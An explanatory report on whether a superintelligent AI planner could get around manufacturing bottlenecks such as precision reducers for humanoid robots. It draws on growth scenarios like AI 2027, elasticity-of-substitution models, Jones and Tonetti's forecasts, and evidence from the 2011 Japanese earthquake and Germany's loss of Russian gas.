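# Whether superintelligent redesign and substitution could get around manufacturing bottlenecks

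## The question and the growth scenarios that depend on it

A manufacturing bottleneck is an input whose limited supply holds down total output while other inputs are plentiful. Humanoid robot production is heading towards one in reducers, the precision gearboxes in each major joint. A reducer lowers a motor's speed and raises its torque so that it can lift a limb. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) compared the parts needed for a fairly simple humanoid with world production of those parts. Each robot needs six planetary reducers, the type that carries the load at the thighs, and suppliers make about 3 million a year. Even if robot makers bought all of them, they could build only 500,000 humanoids a year. They built about 16,000 in 2025, so the limit does not bind yet, but it would bind early in a rapid expansion. Making more of a plentiful part, such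 as cameras, of which suppliers already make 7 billion a year, would not raise the limit.

Based on these figures, humanoid assembly is weakest-link production, in which the scarcest input sets output and more of the others adds little. The other extreme is average-input production, in which plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of another, so output follows a weighted average of them all. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to place an industry between the two. It is 0 if one input cannot replace another at all, below 1 if it is a poor substitute, and above 1 if it is a good one.

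A robot's design sets the inputs each unit needs, but a maker who cannot get enough planetary reducers can try to change the design. Substitution means using a different part or material in the same place. For example, the maker might replace the planetary reducer in the thigh with a strain wave gear. Suppliers make about 12 million of these compact gears a year. Redesign means changing the product or process so that it needs less of the scarce input or none, for instance by mounting two arms on a wheeled base instead of legs. Human engineers already do some of this. Denain and Rivière mention the robotics company Physical Intelligence, which uses better software to get high-precision work out of simple grippers. Tesla, by contrast, puts roughly 50 actuators in each hand of its current Optimus robot. If other makers did the same, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

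Redesign and substitution both require more work after the design is finished. A changed part, material or process has to go through requalification, the testing and approval that come before its use in production. The manufacturer also needs tooling, meaning the machines, moulds and production lines that make a given design in quantity.

The growth scenarios add a superintelligent planner, an AI much better than the best humans at design, engineering and coordination but bound by the same physics. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, suggested that "much better" should mean a lead over the best human twice as large as the best human's lead over the median human. Such a planner would presumably find substitutions and redesigns that no human team would, but it would still have to wait for physical processes such as the cooling of a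 casting. Whether industry could grow very fast after superintelligence depends in part on how much those substitutions and redesigns make up for such delays.

### A million robots a month

The best-known scenario of this kind is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Lifland wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and three others. In the branch where the United States and China keep racing, an AI called Agent-5 is far beyond human experts by 2028. Both governments set up special economic zones where AI plans the economy and officials waive red tape. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Displaced workers come for the high pay, and Agent-5 uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to direct them in every detail of building the factories. Most of the new capacity goes into making more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. *AI 2027*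 estimates that the zones' doubling time would be about a year if they had to supply themselves, and is shorter because they trade with the ordinary economy.

The plan starts from the conversion of car plants to aircraft and tank production in the Second World War, and adds superintelligent managers to speed it up. Existing factories switch to making robots, the robots help build better factories, and those factories make more advanced robots. This continues until the robot economy is as large as the human one and has to find its own raw materials and energy. Under the plan, it will already have built the mining equipment and solar panels it needs by then.

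AI 2027 assumes, in a parenthesis, that superintelligences will have designed the robots to be "both better than existing robots and cheaper to produce". In support, it adds that having Agent-5 direct the builders helps because "its designs are generations ahead". For a later period, it supposes robots so well designed and so intricately made that the whole economy could double in a few weeks. The main text doesn't name any part that the new robots would do without, or estimate how long it would take to get a converted factory making them.

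In the growth scenarios, the economy reproduces itself in under a year "so long as it didn't start to run out of raw materials", and the same condition applies to the faster rates. The evidence for the one-year figure is that a car plant today produces about its own weight in cars within a year. This is a fair guide to how much material a plant can move, but a weaker guide to self-reproduction, because a car plant doesn't make presses or welding lines and buys in many of its parts. Its closure, the share of its own inputs that a production system can make for itself, is low.

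How remarkable a million robots a month would be depends on the kind of robot. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners. *AI 2027* describes "a variety of robots", so an exact comparison is impossible. If they were all humanoids, twelve million a year would be about 750 times the humanoid output of 2025 and 24 times what the present supply of planetary reducers allows. Denain and Rivière also asked how many humanoids ordinary human engineers could produce if enormous demand appeared at the end of 2027. They judged 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. Anything above 15 million would need unusual luck with reducers and probably "austere designs". The scenario's figure is a little above their plausible range and comes two years earlier, so better planning and redesign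 would have to save those two years.

### Where a doubling time of one year comes from

The research group Forethought reached a similar figure with more explicit reasoning. The two estimates are not quite independent, because the AI Futures Project cites an earlier, shorter Forethought treatment and says it basically agrees with it. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the group labels a rough research note, divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold, with workers twice as productive, firms three times as well run and twice as many people in manual jobs. The second stage is fully autonomous robot factories, in which machines collectively make all the machines. The third is nanotechnology, in which very small machines assemble a wide range of structures.

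Forethought's one-year estimate applies to the start of the second stage and assumes today's physical technology, run by cheap, abundant AI. The group worked it out in two ways.

One way to estimate the doubling time is to calculate how long existing capital takes to produce its own value. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (Forethought's text has "bn" for both, evidently a slip, but the ratio is the same). Dividing the second figure by the first gives about two years. Forethought notes that complex factories often take more than a year to build, which counts slightly against this estimate. Human labour makes up very roughly half of costs, but Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to outweigh that. Finally, superhuman management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, bringing it to a year or less. Without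 that last factor the estimate stays at about two years, so the headline figure depends on a guess about how much better a planner could run existing machines.

The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the average productivity would earn $240,000 a year, so at a cost of about $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought calls this too simplistic. The robot's price assumes rented factory space, but a robot population that doubles every year needs new factories, and spreading a factory's cost over one year instead of ten makes that part of the price ten times larger. Building the factories in weeks would cost even more. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, and free AI thinking lowers it to about one. Forethought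 gives this method less weight, and ends the appendix with a looser estimate for real conditions, "on the order of a few years".

Neither estimate includes redesigned products. Forethought accounts for redesign only afterwards, when it lets growth speed up. Based on past cost declines in other industries, it expects the growth rate to double after the number of robots has doubled one to five times, because robots become easier to make. For the case without such improvement, it says it is "ignoring resource constraints for simplicity", and elsewhere it expects energy, not raw materials, to limit how many robots the earth can support. More important here is a caveat at the very end. Forethought grants that one kind of machine or factory could hold back everything if it improves more slowly than the rest and "there's no alternative with a more favourable experience curve", so the central issue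 is whether such an alternative exists.

Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving has since done a much more detailed version of the first calculation, also without redesign, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder took US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, replaced human labour with robots and computers, and computed the fastest rate at which such an economy could copy itself. At that rate, the economy doubles about once a year with 2017 production methods, and in well under two years when construction delays are included.

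Binder also fills part of the gap that *AI 2027* leaves on raw materials. The technical version, *AI industrial takeoff part 1* (2026), allows for mines needing two to three times as much equipment per tonne of copper, nickel, lead or zinc as ores get poorer. The extra equipment lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02 from 0.788 a year, a rate that means doubling every ten to eleven months. Oil is a harder problem, because building an economy four times the present size by today's methods would largely exhaust it.

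This makes the case for fast growth depend less on brilliant new products than *AI 2027* suggests. But Binder's rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Binder finds that, starting from today's mix, total output takes several years to double and electricity generation takes about four. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models how investment from the existing economy helps start the autonomous one. More investment raises the autonomous economy's output over time but doesn't change its long-run growth rate.

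The tables may also be too coarse to show some bottlenecks. A reader of the technical version thought advanced chips might well be the main bottleneck. Binder doubted it, since chips are a small part of the capital required, but allowed that a chip shortage could be "hidden within a larger sector" of the model. A shortage of precision reducers could be hidden in the same way. An input that accounts for a small share of total cost can still be a bottleneck if nothing can replace it.

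### What changed in 2026

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates but not its growth rates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable AI progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July, based on newer data. On the AXRP podcast, Lifland put the median date for superintelligence at about 2036. Kokotajlo expects faster progress, and that summer he gave the end of 2028 as a median for the full automation of AI research.

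In July the group published a second scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which superintelligence would arrive in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments agreed to delay it. It is a recommendation rather than a forecast, but its economics still reflect what the group thinks is physically possible. Rodriguez and Kokotajlo (2026), in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, discuss growth of about 85% a year by 2032–33, a doubling time of a little over thirteen months, under a treaty that caps growth at one doubling a year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the special economic zones also return, now as the only places where AI-assisted growth is allowed, with all parties watching. AI in those years matches top human experts. If anything, the group now expects about the same speed from a less capable AI planner. Forethought appears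 not to have revised its 2025 estimate.

### What else a factory waits for

Sceptics can accept that the planner would produce better designs, because they think design is only one of several steps that hold up production. Denain and Rivière give six to nine months as the best case for a new plant in China and two years or more for most Western countries, and putting up the building is less of the work than installing and qualifying precision equipment, developing the process and training the workers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* records the same objection from economists, who pointed out that power plants and robot factories take many years to build. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's co-authors, lists factory build times and regulation among the sources of delay that sceptics expect. The economists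 Jones and Tonetti make the general point that even when fast-improving machines do most tasks, the slowly improving tasks constrain output. *AI 2027* itself describes such a constraint in 2028, when new medicines arrive weekly but still pass through the US drug regulator at an "excruciatingly slow" speed. If a new robot joint took eighteen months from first sketch to volume production, and design took three of those months (illustrative figures), a planner that designed instantly would save one sixth of the time.

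How much this matters depends on the part and the deadline. Output cannot exceed the supply of the scarcest part divided by the number each unit uses. A million humanoids a month is 24 times what the current supply of planetary reducers allows, so reaching it would take more reducers, fewer reducers per robot, or both. Denain and Rivière treat a doubling of reducer output by 2028 as a reasonable floor. If output only doubled, redesign would have to supply the remaining factor of twelve by cutting planetary reducers from six per robot to one for every two robots, which in effect means building robots without them. They think reducer output could plausibly grow ten- to thirtyfold by 2030 if demand is heavy, and at the upper end of that range the same target would need no redesign.

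The test is whether, when one scarce input limits a product's output, a superintelligent planner can within a year reach volume production of a version that does the same useful work with half as much of that input. The year includes requalification and tooling, and the new version must not make some other input just as scarce. The test uses half and a year because, if the supply of the input stays fixed, doubling output in a year requires halving the amount each unit uses in that time. In average-input production, growth would slow only a little even if the planner failed this test for many parts, but in weakest-link production one failure could be enough to hold growth back.

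## When output follows the scarcest input and when it follows the average

Economists usually cover the whole range between weakest-link and average-input production with one formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

Y = (a₁x₁^r + a₂x₂^r + … + aₙxₙ^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output. Each x is the amount of one input as a multiple of its starting amount, and each a is that input's weight. The weights add up to 1 and match the inputs' shares of total cost at the start. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which enters the formula only through the exponent r.

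If σ is very large, r is close to 1 and output is essentially the weighted average of the inputs, so any input can replace any other. At σ = 1 the exponent is zero and the formula breaks down, but as σ approaches 1, output approaches x₁^a₁ × x₂^a₂ × …, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function. In that case, 1% more of an input with a weight of 0.1 always adds about 0.1% to output. As σ falls towards 0, output approaches the smallest of the x's.

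Output has a ceiling when σ is below 1, because r is then negative. As an input grows, its quantity raised to a negative power shrinks toward zero, so an unlimited input adds nothing to the sum in the brackets, and the scarce inputs alone determine output.

Suppose a product needs ten inputs with equal weights, and nine of them become plentiful while the tenth stays fixed (illustrative figures).

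| σ | Output if the nine grow tenfold | Output if the nine are unlimited | Fixed input's share of income after the tenfold rise (10% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 1.0 times | 100% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 times | 1.8 times | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.3 times | 10 times | 53% |
| 1 | 7.9 times | no ceiling | 10% |
| Perfect substitutes | 9.1 times | no ceiling | 1% |

At σ = 0.2, doubling the nine inputs multiplies output by 1.6, and increasing them further can never multiply it by more than 1.8. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is more than five times as high. The ceiling for a fixed input with weight a is (1/a)^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is very sensitive to σ, so two people who agree that inputs are poor substitutes can still disagree widely about how much growth is possible.

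The last column shows how important an input with a small share of costs, like the chips in Binder's model, can become once everything else is plentiful. If σ is 0.2, the fixed input's share of income rises from a tenth to nearly all of it. Its price rises with its share, which gives its users a very strong reason to find designs that don't need it.

The formula applies one σ to every pair of inputs, although a robot's motors can probably replace its gearboxes more easily than they can replace its control chip. It also keeps σ the same however scarce an input gets, and it leaves out time, so a response that takes a week looks the same as one that takes ten years.

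### O-rings and weak links

The formula above deals with quantities, but a shortage of quality can hold back output in much the same way. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger was lost because rubber seals called O-rings turned brittle in record cold and leaked. The accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development (1993), according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). In Kremer's theory, workers make a product through a series of tasks, each done with some quality between 0 and 1, and the product's value depends on all those qualities multiplied together.

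Suppose a product requires ten tasks, each with a quality of 0.99, and its value depends on those qualities multiplied together. The product keeps 90% of its full value. If the quality of one task slips to 0.5, the value drops to 46%, and perfecting the other nine raises it only to 50%. Multiplication is the σ = 1 case, in which output has no ceiling if the quantities of other inputs can keep growing, but here there is a ceiling because quality can't exceed 1. A firm also can't get around this limit by replacing one good worker with two mediocre ones.

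Kremer used this to explain why fairly small differences in skill go with very large differences in wages and output between countries. It also complicates the growth scenarios, because a flaw does more damage when everything around it works well. If a superintelligent planner runs the rest of production almost perfectly, an unreliable joint in a robot destroys more value than it would in a badly run factory.

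Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, extended the idea from one product to a whole economy in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2011). Industries buy much of what they use from one another, so a problem in one spreads to others and back again. Expensive electricity makes construction more expensive, for example, which makes it harder to build power stations. Suppose, for illustration, that half of every product's cost goes on other products. A 1% loss of productivity in every industry then reduces output by 1% directly, another 0.5% through more expensive inputs, 0.25% through the inputs to those inputs, and so on, for a total of 2%. Jones combined this multiplier with a low elasticity of substitution, so that trouble in one essential industry can reduce output in many others.

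The same multiplier works in reverse, so a redesign that removes a shared bottleneck helps every industry downstream of it. Robots are an obvious case if they help build the factories that make their own parts.

### Choosing among recipes

In both theories, the list of tasks or inputs is given, but a designer can change it. A recipe is one workable design with a fixed list of inputs per unit of output. Suppose a robot maker has two recipes (the figures are again illustrative). Recipe A needs 10 gearboxes and 20 motors per robot. Recipe B needs only 2 gearboxes but 40 motors, perhaps because most of its joints use extra motors instead of a gearbox to get enough torque. Within each recipe, σ is 0 because a spare motor is useless without the gearboxes that go with it.

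The maker has 1,000 gearboxes and can buy varying numbers of motors.

| Motors available | Robots from A alone | Robots from B alone | Robots from the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 144 |
| 8,000 | 100 | 200 | 233 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 500 | 500 |

With 4,000 motors, a maker using only recipe A runs out of gearboxes with half the motors unused, and a maker using only recipe B runs out of motors with 800 gearboxes unused. Making 89 robots by recipe A and 55 by recipe B uses nearly all of both parts. When the supply of motors doubles, the maker using both recipes shifts towards B and output rises by 62%, whereas a maker who knew only recipe A would gain nothing.

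Between 2,000 and 20,000 motors, the best mix makes (gearboxes ÷ 18) + (motors ÷ 45) robots, ignoring fractions. This is a weighted sum, as with perfect substitutes, in which one gearbox is worth two and a half motors. So a factory's output can follow the average of its inputs even though neither of its products allows any substitution. At 20,000 motors, every robot follows recipe B and all the gearboxes are used, so more motors would not add any robots.

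A third recipe that used even fewer gearboxes would raise the cap, but it would typically need more extra motors for each gearbox saved. Moving from A to B saves 8 gearboxes per robot and takes 20 more motors. Suppose the third recipe needs 1 gearbox and 120 motors per robot. Compared with B, it saves one gearbox and takes 80 more motors. It raises the cap from 500 robots to 1,000, but making 1,000 would take 120,000 motors. With 40,000 motors, the best mix of B and the third recipe makes 600 robots. In general, the recipe that uses the fewest gearboxes sets the cap. Only a recipe with no gearboxes removes it, and output is then limited by the next input to run short.

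Recipe B also shows why a redesign must not make another input just as scarce. It needs four fifths fewer gearboxes, but a factory with 4,000 motors that switched over completely would still make only 100 robots. With 8,000 motors, it would make 200.

Kremer's multiplication gives recipe B a disadvantage that the table leaves out. Recipe A has 30 of these parts and recipe B has 42. If each part works with a probability of 99% and the robot needs all of them, 74% of the A robots would work but only 66% of the B robots. To match A, B would need parts that work about 99.3% of the time. A design that avoids a scarce part by using more of the common ones therefore needs more reliable common parts, or must tolerate some failures.

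Jones gave the general version of this in an earlier paper, *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (2005). Each idea in the model is a technique for combining capital and labour, and on its own it allows little substitution between them. The production function for the whole economy gives the most that anyone could produce from given inputs by choosing the best of all known techniques, so it is their envelope. Because producers can switch techniques, the envelope allows more substitution than any single technique. Jones showed that if the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail, the envelope tends towards the Cobb–Douglas form, with σ = 1 and no ceiling on output.

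That is encouraging for the view that superintelligent design could get around bottlenecks, since a planner that produces ideas quickly would fill out the envelope quickly. But the result depends on the Pareto distribution's long tail, which means that further search will eventually find a technique twice as good as the current best. This may be roughly true of ideas in general, but it can't be true of gearboxes per robot if physics sets a minimum below which the joint no longer carries its load. Then searching would make production more and more like an average until designs got close to the minimum, after which the scarcest input would again limit output.

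Time has much the same effect as extra recipes. The economist Paul Samuelson used the term Le Chatelier principle, borrowed from chemistry, for the rule that a firm responds more to a change in an input's price once it has had time to adjust its other inputs. (Strictly, the rule holds only for small changes.) In the first month of a gearbox shortage, a maker whose production line fits only recipe A can do nothing, so its σ is 0. A year later it may have a line for recipe B, and in ten years it might have recipes that nobody has thought of yet. A measured σ therefore applies to a particular length of time, which matters when comparing estimates of how easily industries have replaced missing inputs. A superintelligent planner would in effect try to reach the ten-year σ in the first year, but it could shorten only the part of the delay that consists of thinking.

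### Jones and Tonetti's forecasts

*Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, gives the best-developed forecast based on weak links. It divides production into a fixed range of tasks and combines them with a CES function whose σ is below 1, so it is hard to substitute one task for another. Within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and a firm automates the task when machines become cheaper.

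Jones and Tonetti keep the range of tasks fixed. They point out that if tasks are complements, inventing an extra one could easily reduce output, since it is one more thing that has to go right. Instead, they let people invent new methods, or "new procedures", for old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. The firm uses whichever procedure is cheapest, and a better procedure is mathematically the same as higher productivity in that task.

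Jones and Tonetti have lowered σ with almost every draft. In January they told a conference of Californian economists that their baseline was 0.5. In March it was 0.3. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor and heard Jones speak at the Manifest forecasting festival, cites 0.2 from a later version.

The March draft gives two arguments for a low value of σ. The first is that estimates of how easily capital replaces labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks, so Jones and Tonetti reason that σ between the tasks themselves must be lower still. The second is that the share of business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip today has 50 million times more transistors than one from the 1970s. This is what should happen when something becomes very cheap but cannot replace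 the inputs used with it. Jones (2026) gives the example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly, while a human still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Both arguments seem reasonable for broad tasks, but neither establishes how well one physical part can replace another. The σ between motors and gearboxes could be higher or lower than that between accounting and welding.

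The results depend heavily on σ. If AI did all cognitive work without limit, and this work were a third of the economy, GDP would rise by 50% in the January version and 18% in the March one. At σ = 0.75, it would more than triple. Conversable Economist reports that Jones, in a journal essay from the summer, calculates that GDP would rise by 19% if unlimited AI replaced half of all inputs. The ceiling formula gives that figure if σ is 0.2.

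A low σ also means that failures reduce output far more than successes raise it. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, quotes two of Jones and Tonetti's results. Making tasks worth 1% of GDP ten times more productive raises output by less than 1%, whereas making them ten times less productive cuts output by 68% before anyone has had time to adjust. The CES formula gives the same 68% fall if σ is 0.2, and a 39% fall if σ is 0.3. A planner that could quickly switch to other recipes would help most when productivity drops like this.

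For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. In one of their two scenarios, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, in which machines improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Growth then rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. Whether the last few tasks are eventually automated makes hardly any difference for the next 75 years.

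In the other case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, meaning that nothing in the model limits growth any more. By May, Jones was calling this case "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, and its growth rate had risen to 13%, which McCluskey dates to 2040.

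Even in the fast case, output grows far more slowly than in the growth scenarios, where it doubles in about a year. Other economists' forecasts are closer to the slow case. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep growing very rapidly, but they consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a reasonable baseline.

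One result in the historical half of the March paper supports redesign. If American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. In car manufacturing, stopping in 1987 would have eliminated 57% of the growth over the next thirty years. The tasks that had no machines soon limited the gains from improving existing machines, and most of the growth came from changing how those tasks were done.

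These figures are less certain than their precision suggests. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and label which ones firms had automated by each decade. They call this their one "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, which removes most of the basis for the first forecast. The car industry result is somewhat more robust, because the gap there would still be 1.4 points.

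### Whether the model already allows redesign

Whether redesign fits into a fixed list of tasks depends on how the tasks are worded. A robot without reducers can't perform the task "fit a planetary reducer at the thigh", so output is zero. But it could perform the task "move the thigh under load" with a direct-drive motor, a cable or a hydraulic cylinder. Jones and Tonetti's example, tilling the soil, is worded like the second task. Their data also include every redesign that human engineers managed between 1950 and 2023, since these show up as improvements in machines.

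They include redesign at past speeds. In the fast case, machines initially improve by about 10% a year at the average task, including half a percentage point for the improvement in people. At that rate, the machinery needed for a given amount of work halves in about seven years. In the slow case, halving takes seventeen years, whereas this report's test allows one. Progress speeds up later in both cases, but a planner that regularly passed the test would be improving bottleneck tasks several times faster than even the computer industry has improved its own.

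The model also makes substitution too easy, because it treats all capital as a single pool that firms can move freely between tasks. A shortage of reducers can't arise in such an economy, because idle camera factories would instantly become reducer factories. Only human labour stays scarce, so most of the debate about the paper has been about labour.

McCluskey objects on Bayesian Investor that the low σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. He expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He thinks Jones and Tonetti's model would produce the same forecast if given his assumptions. That seems right as far as the model goes, since it produces explosive growth once every task is automated, and the disagreement is then mainly about dates. In their review *Explosive growth from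 AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu assumed that full automation would eventually raise world output a hundredfold and varied only how complementary the tasks were. The stronger the complementarity, the more of the growth came at the very end, when the last tasks were automated.

But σ stops mattering only for the choice between people and machines. An economy run entirely by robots still needs gearboxes, magnets and electricity, and some σ still describes how well each can replace the others. McCluskey more or less accepts this, and expects weak links after 2030 to be things like energy limits. He also says that robots are now held back mostly by ordinary hardware engineering. If so, removing the human bottleneck depends on first solving some of the physical ones.

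In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) responds to Jones and Tonetti's January draft, which found output only 4% above trend by 2040. Coey points out that their model has no separate stock of digital workers that could grow on its own schedule, and that it gives AI no special role in AI research. The model also leaves out the possibility that people and machines might do bottleneck tasks together, in which case better machines would help with those tasks too. Digital workers would relieve a shortage of engineers, but they wouldn't directly relieve a shortage of parts.

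Coey also doubts that finding ideas would work the same way once AI is doing the research. Jones and Tonetti assume that each advance makes the next one considerably harder, and set the exponent that governs this at −2. Their measure of how strongly growth feeds on itself is then 0.95 in the slow case, and growth explodes only if the measure is above 1. Raising the exponent to −1, with nothing else changed, would bring the measure to about 1.4. But the measure was also 1.4 in the January version, and Jones and Tonetti calculated that the explosion would still take about 178 years. Easier discovery across the board would bring very fast growth close only if discovery were much easier than an exponent of −1 implies.

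Coey's other objection matters most for manufacturing. The model allows for redesign, but no one can aim it at particular tasks. A single stock of ideas raises the productivity of machines by the same percentage in every task, so machines remain worst at the same tasks. Coey expects firms to aim their research at the bottlenecks, because that is where it would be most profitable, and a superintelligent planner would surely do the same.

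In the ten-input example, steering redesign toward the scarcest input could raise output substantially. At σ = 0.2, with nine inputs already up tenfold, improving those nine further adds almost nothing, but a redesign that gets twice as much out of the tenth nearly doubles output, from 1.8 to 3.5 times the starting level. If two inputs had stayed fixed, the same redesign of only one of them would raise output by just 17%. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is "vastly easier" than building a model with them, and nobody appears to have built this one yet. The model would need to include how many inputs become scarce at about the same time and how long each redesign takes to reach the factory.

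## How easily industries have replaced missing inputs

Much of the evidence on σ comes from events such as earthquakes and wars that unexpectedly cut off an input. Economists compare output before and after the event to estimate how well firms managed without the input. Their estimates depend heavily on how long after the event they measure output.

### The first months

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and a tsunami struck Tohoku, in north-east Japan. Japanese manufacturing output fell by about 15 percentage points within a month and did not return to trend until July. American factories that relied on Japanese parts lost their supply, although nothing had happened to their own machines or workers. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2015) used US Census records to follow these factories month by month.

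Boehm and colleagues focused on the American affiliates of Japanese multinationals, which spent about 22% of their costs on inputs from Japan, compared with 1% at other firms. They compared these affiliates with other multinationals, weighted to match in size and industry. Most firms had no monthly output figures, so they used exports to Canada and Mexico as a proxy and checked it against production at car plants. Output at the Japanese affiliates fell almost one-for-one with their imported inputs, with no lag, as it would if the elasticity of substitution (σ) were zero.

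They then fitted a CES function to 550 firms, using data from the six months on either side of the earthquake. For the Japanese affiliates, σ was 0.2 between Japanese materials and other materials, and 0.03 between materials as a whole and capital and labour combined. For other firms that bought from Japan, σ between materials was somewhat higher, at 0.42 to 0.62. The estimates are imprecise (the 95% range for the 0.2 runs from 0.02 to 0.43), but the estimates between materials are all well below 1.

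About 86% of the affiliates' imported inputs came from within their own corporate group, so many were presumably specialised parts that no outside supplier had in stock. The shortage also lasted only a few months, and few firms would redesign a product or approve a new supplier to get through so short a disruption. Boehm and colleagues say their estimates apply to shocks of about this length. The figures measure what a factory can do with the designs, tools and contracts it already has.

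In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (2016), Barrot and Sauvagnat tested whether specialised parts make missing inputs hard to replace. They followed 2,051 American companies through 41 natural disasters, including hurricanes, blizzards and floods. When a disaster struck the county where a supplier had its headquarters, the customer's sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, with the largest drop about a year later. This was a large effect, given that these suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' costs. Customers did not make up the lost sales afterwards.

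Barrot and Sauvagnat classed a supplier as specific if it worked in an industry with differentiated goods, spent heavily on research or held many patents. Losing a specific supplier cut the customer's sales growth by 3 to 5 percentage points. For other suppliers the effect was mostly too small to distinguish from zero, presumably because the customer could buy the same thing elsewhere. So a superintelligent planner would help most when a firm lost a part from a specific supplier, since the firm would otherwise have to wait for that supplier to recover.

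### After a year

Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) studied the same earthquake inside Japan over a longer period, using records of who bought from whom for roughly half of all Japanese firms. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of national output, but the damage spread well beyond them. In the following year, sales growth fell by 3.8 percentage points at firms with a supplier in the disaster area, by 2.8 points at those firms' own customers, and by 3.1 points at suppliers to the stricken firms. In the model that Carvalho and colleagues fitted to these data, the disaster reduced Japan's growth that year by 0.47 percentage points. Without trade links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the reduction would have been 0.21 points.

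Carvalho and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1.18 between inputs from different suppliers, and of 0.60 between those inputs as a group and capital and labour. Under other assumptions about the damage and the weight of bought-in inputs, the first estimate ranged from 1.11 to 1.29 and the second from 0.40 to 0.69. So after a year, one supplier's goods could replace another's slightly more easily than in the benchmark case of σ = 1. One likely reason is that firms with partners in the disaster area tended to form new trading links, which Carvalho and colleagues report in a summary of an early draft.

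An average σ of 1.18 does not rule out bottlenecks. The method treats every input as equally replaceable, so it could miss a few parts with a σ near zero, which would be the bottlenecks.

### Germany without Russian gas

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany bought about 55% of its natural gas from Russia. In early March, Rüdiger Bachmann and co-authors published a forecast, written in ten days, of what a sudden cut-off would do to the German economy. Their model covered 30 sectors in 40 countries, and its worst result was a 2.3% loss of output. They rounded this up to 3% to allow for omitted effects, and forecast that output would fall by 1–3% in the first year.

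Industry expected far worse. Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, asked whether Germans knowingly wanted "to destroy our entire economy". Studies funded by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6–12%.

Russia cut gas deliveries sharply in June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. German GDP still grew by nearly 2% in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) concluded in *The Power of Substitution* that the forecast had been about right. Moll and Schularick had helped write that forecast, so they were assessing their own work. All three concede that actual GDP cannot be compared directly with a forecast of losses relative to a Germany that kept its gas. But they point out that a 12% loss would mean the economy would otherwise have grown by about 12%, which is implausible.

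They explain that when an input is a small part of the economy, a shortage reduces output far less if σ is just above zero than if it is exactly zero. Gas made up about 1% of German spending. A 20% cut in gas would reduce output by 20% if σ were 0, but by only 2.7% if σ were 0.05. They add that the industrialists may have been right about their own plants, many of which could not run on anything else, but that it was a mistake to assume the same of the whole economy, where buyers can turn to other plants, products and countries.

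How much of this was substitution in the engineering sense? Moll and colleagues compared July 2022 to March 2023 with the same months in earlier years. Germany lost gas supplies equal to 41% of its earlier consumption and put another 10% into storage. It covered the gap with extra imports from other countries, equal to about 33% of earlier consumption, and by using about 20% less gas.

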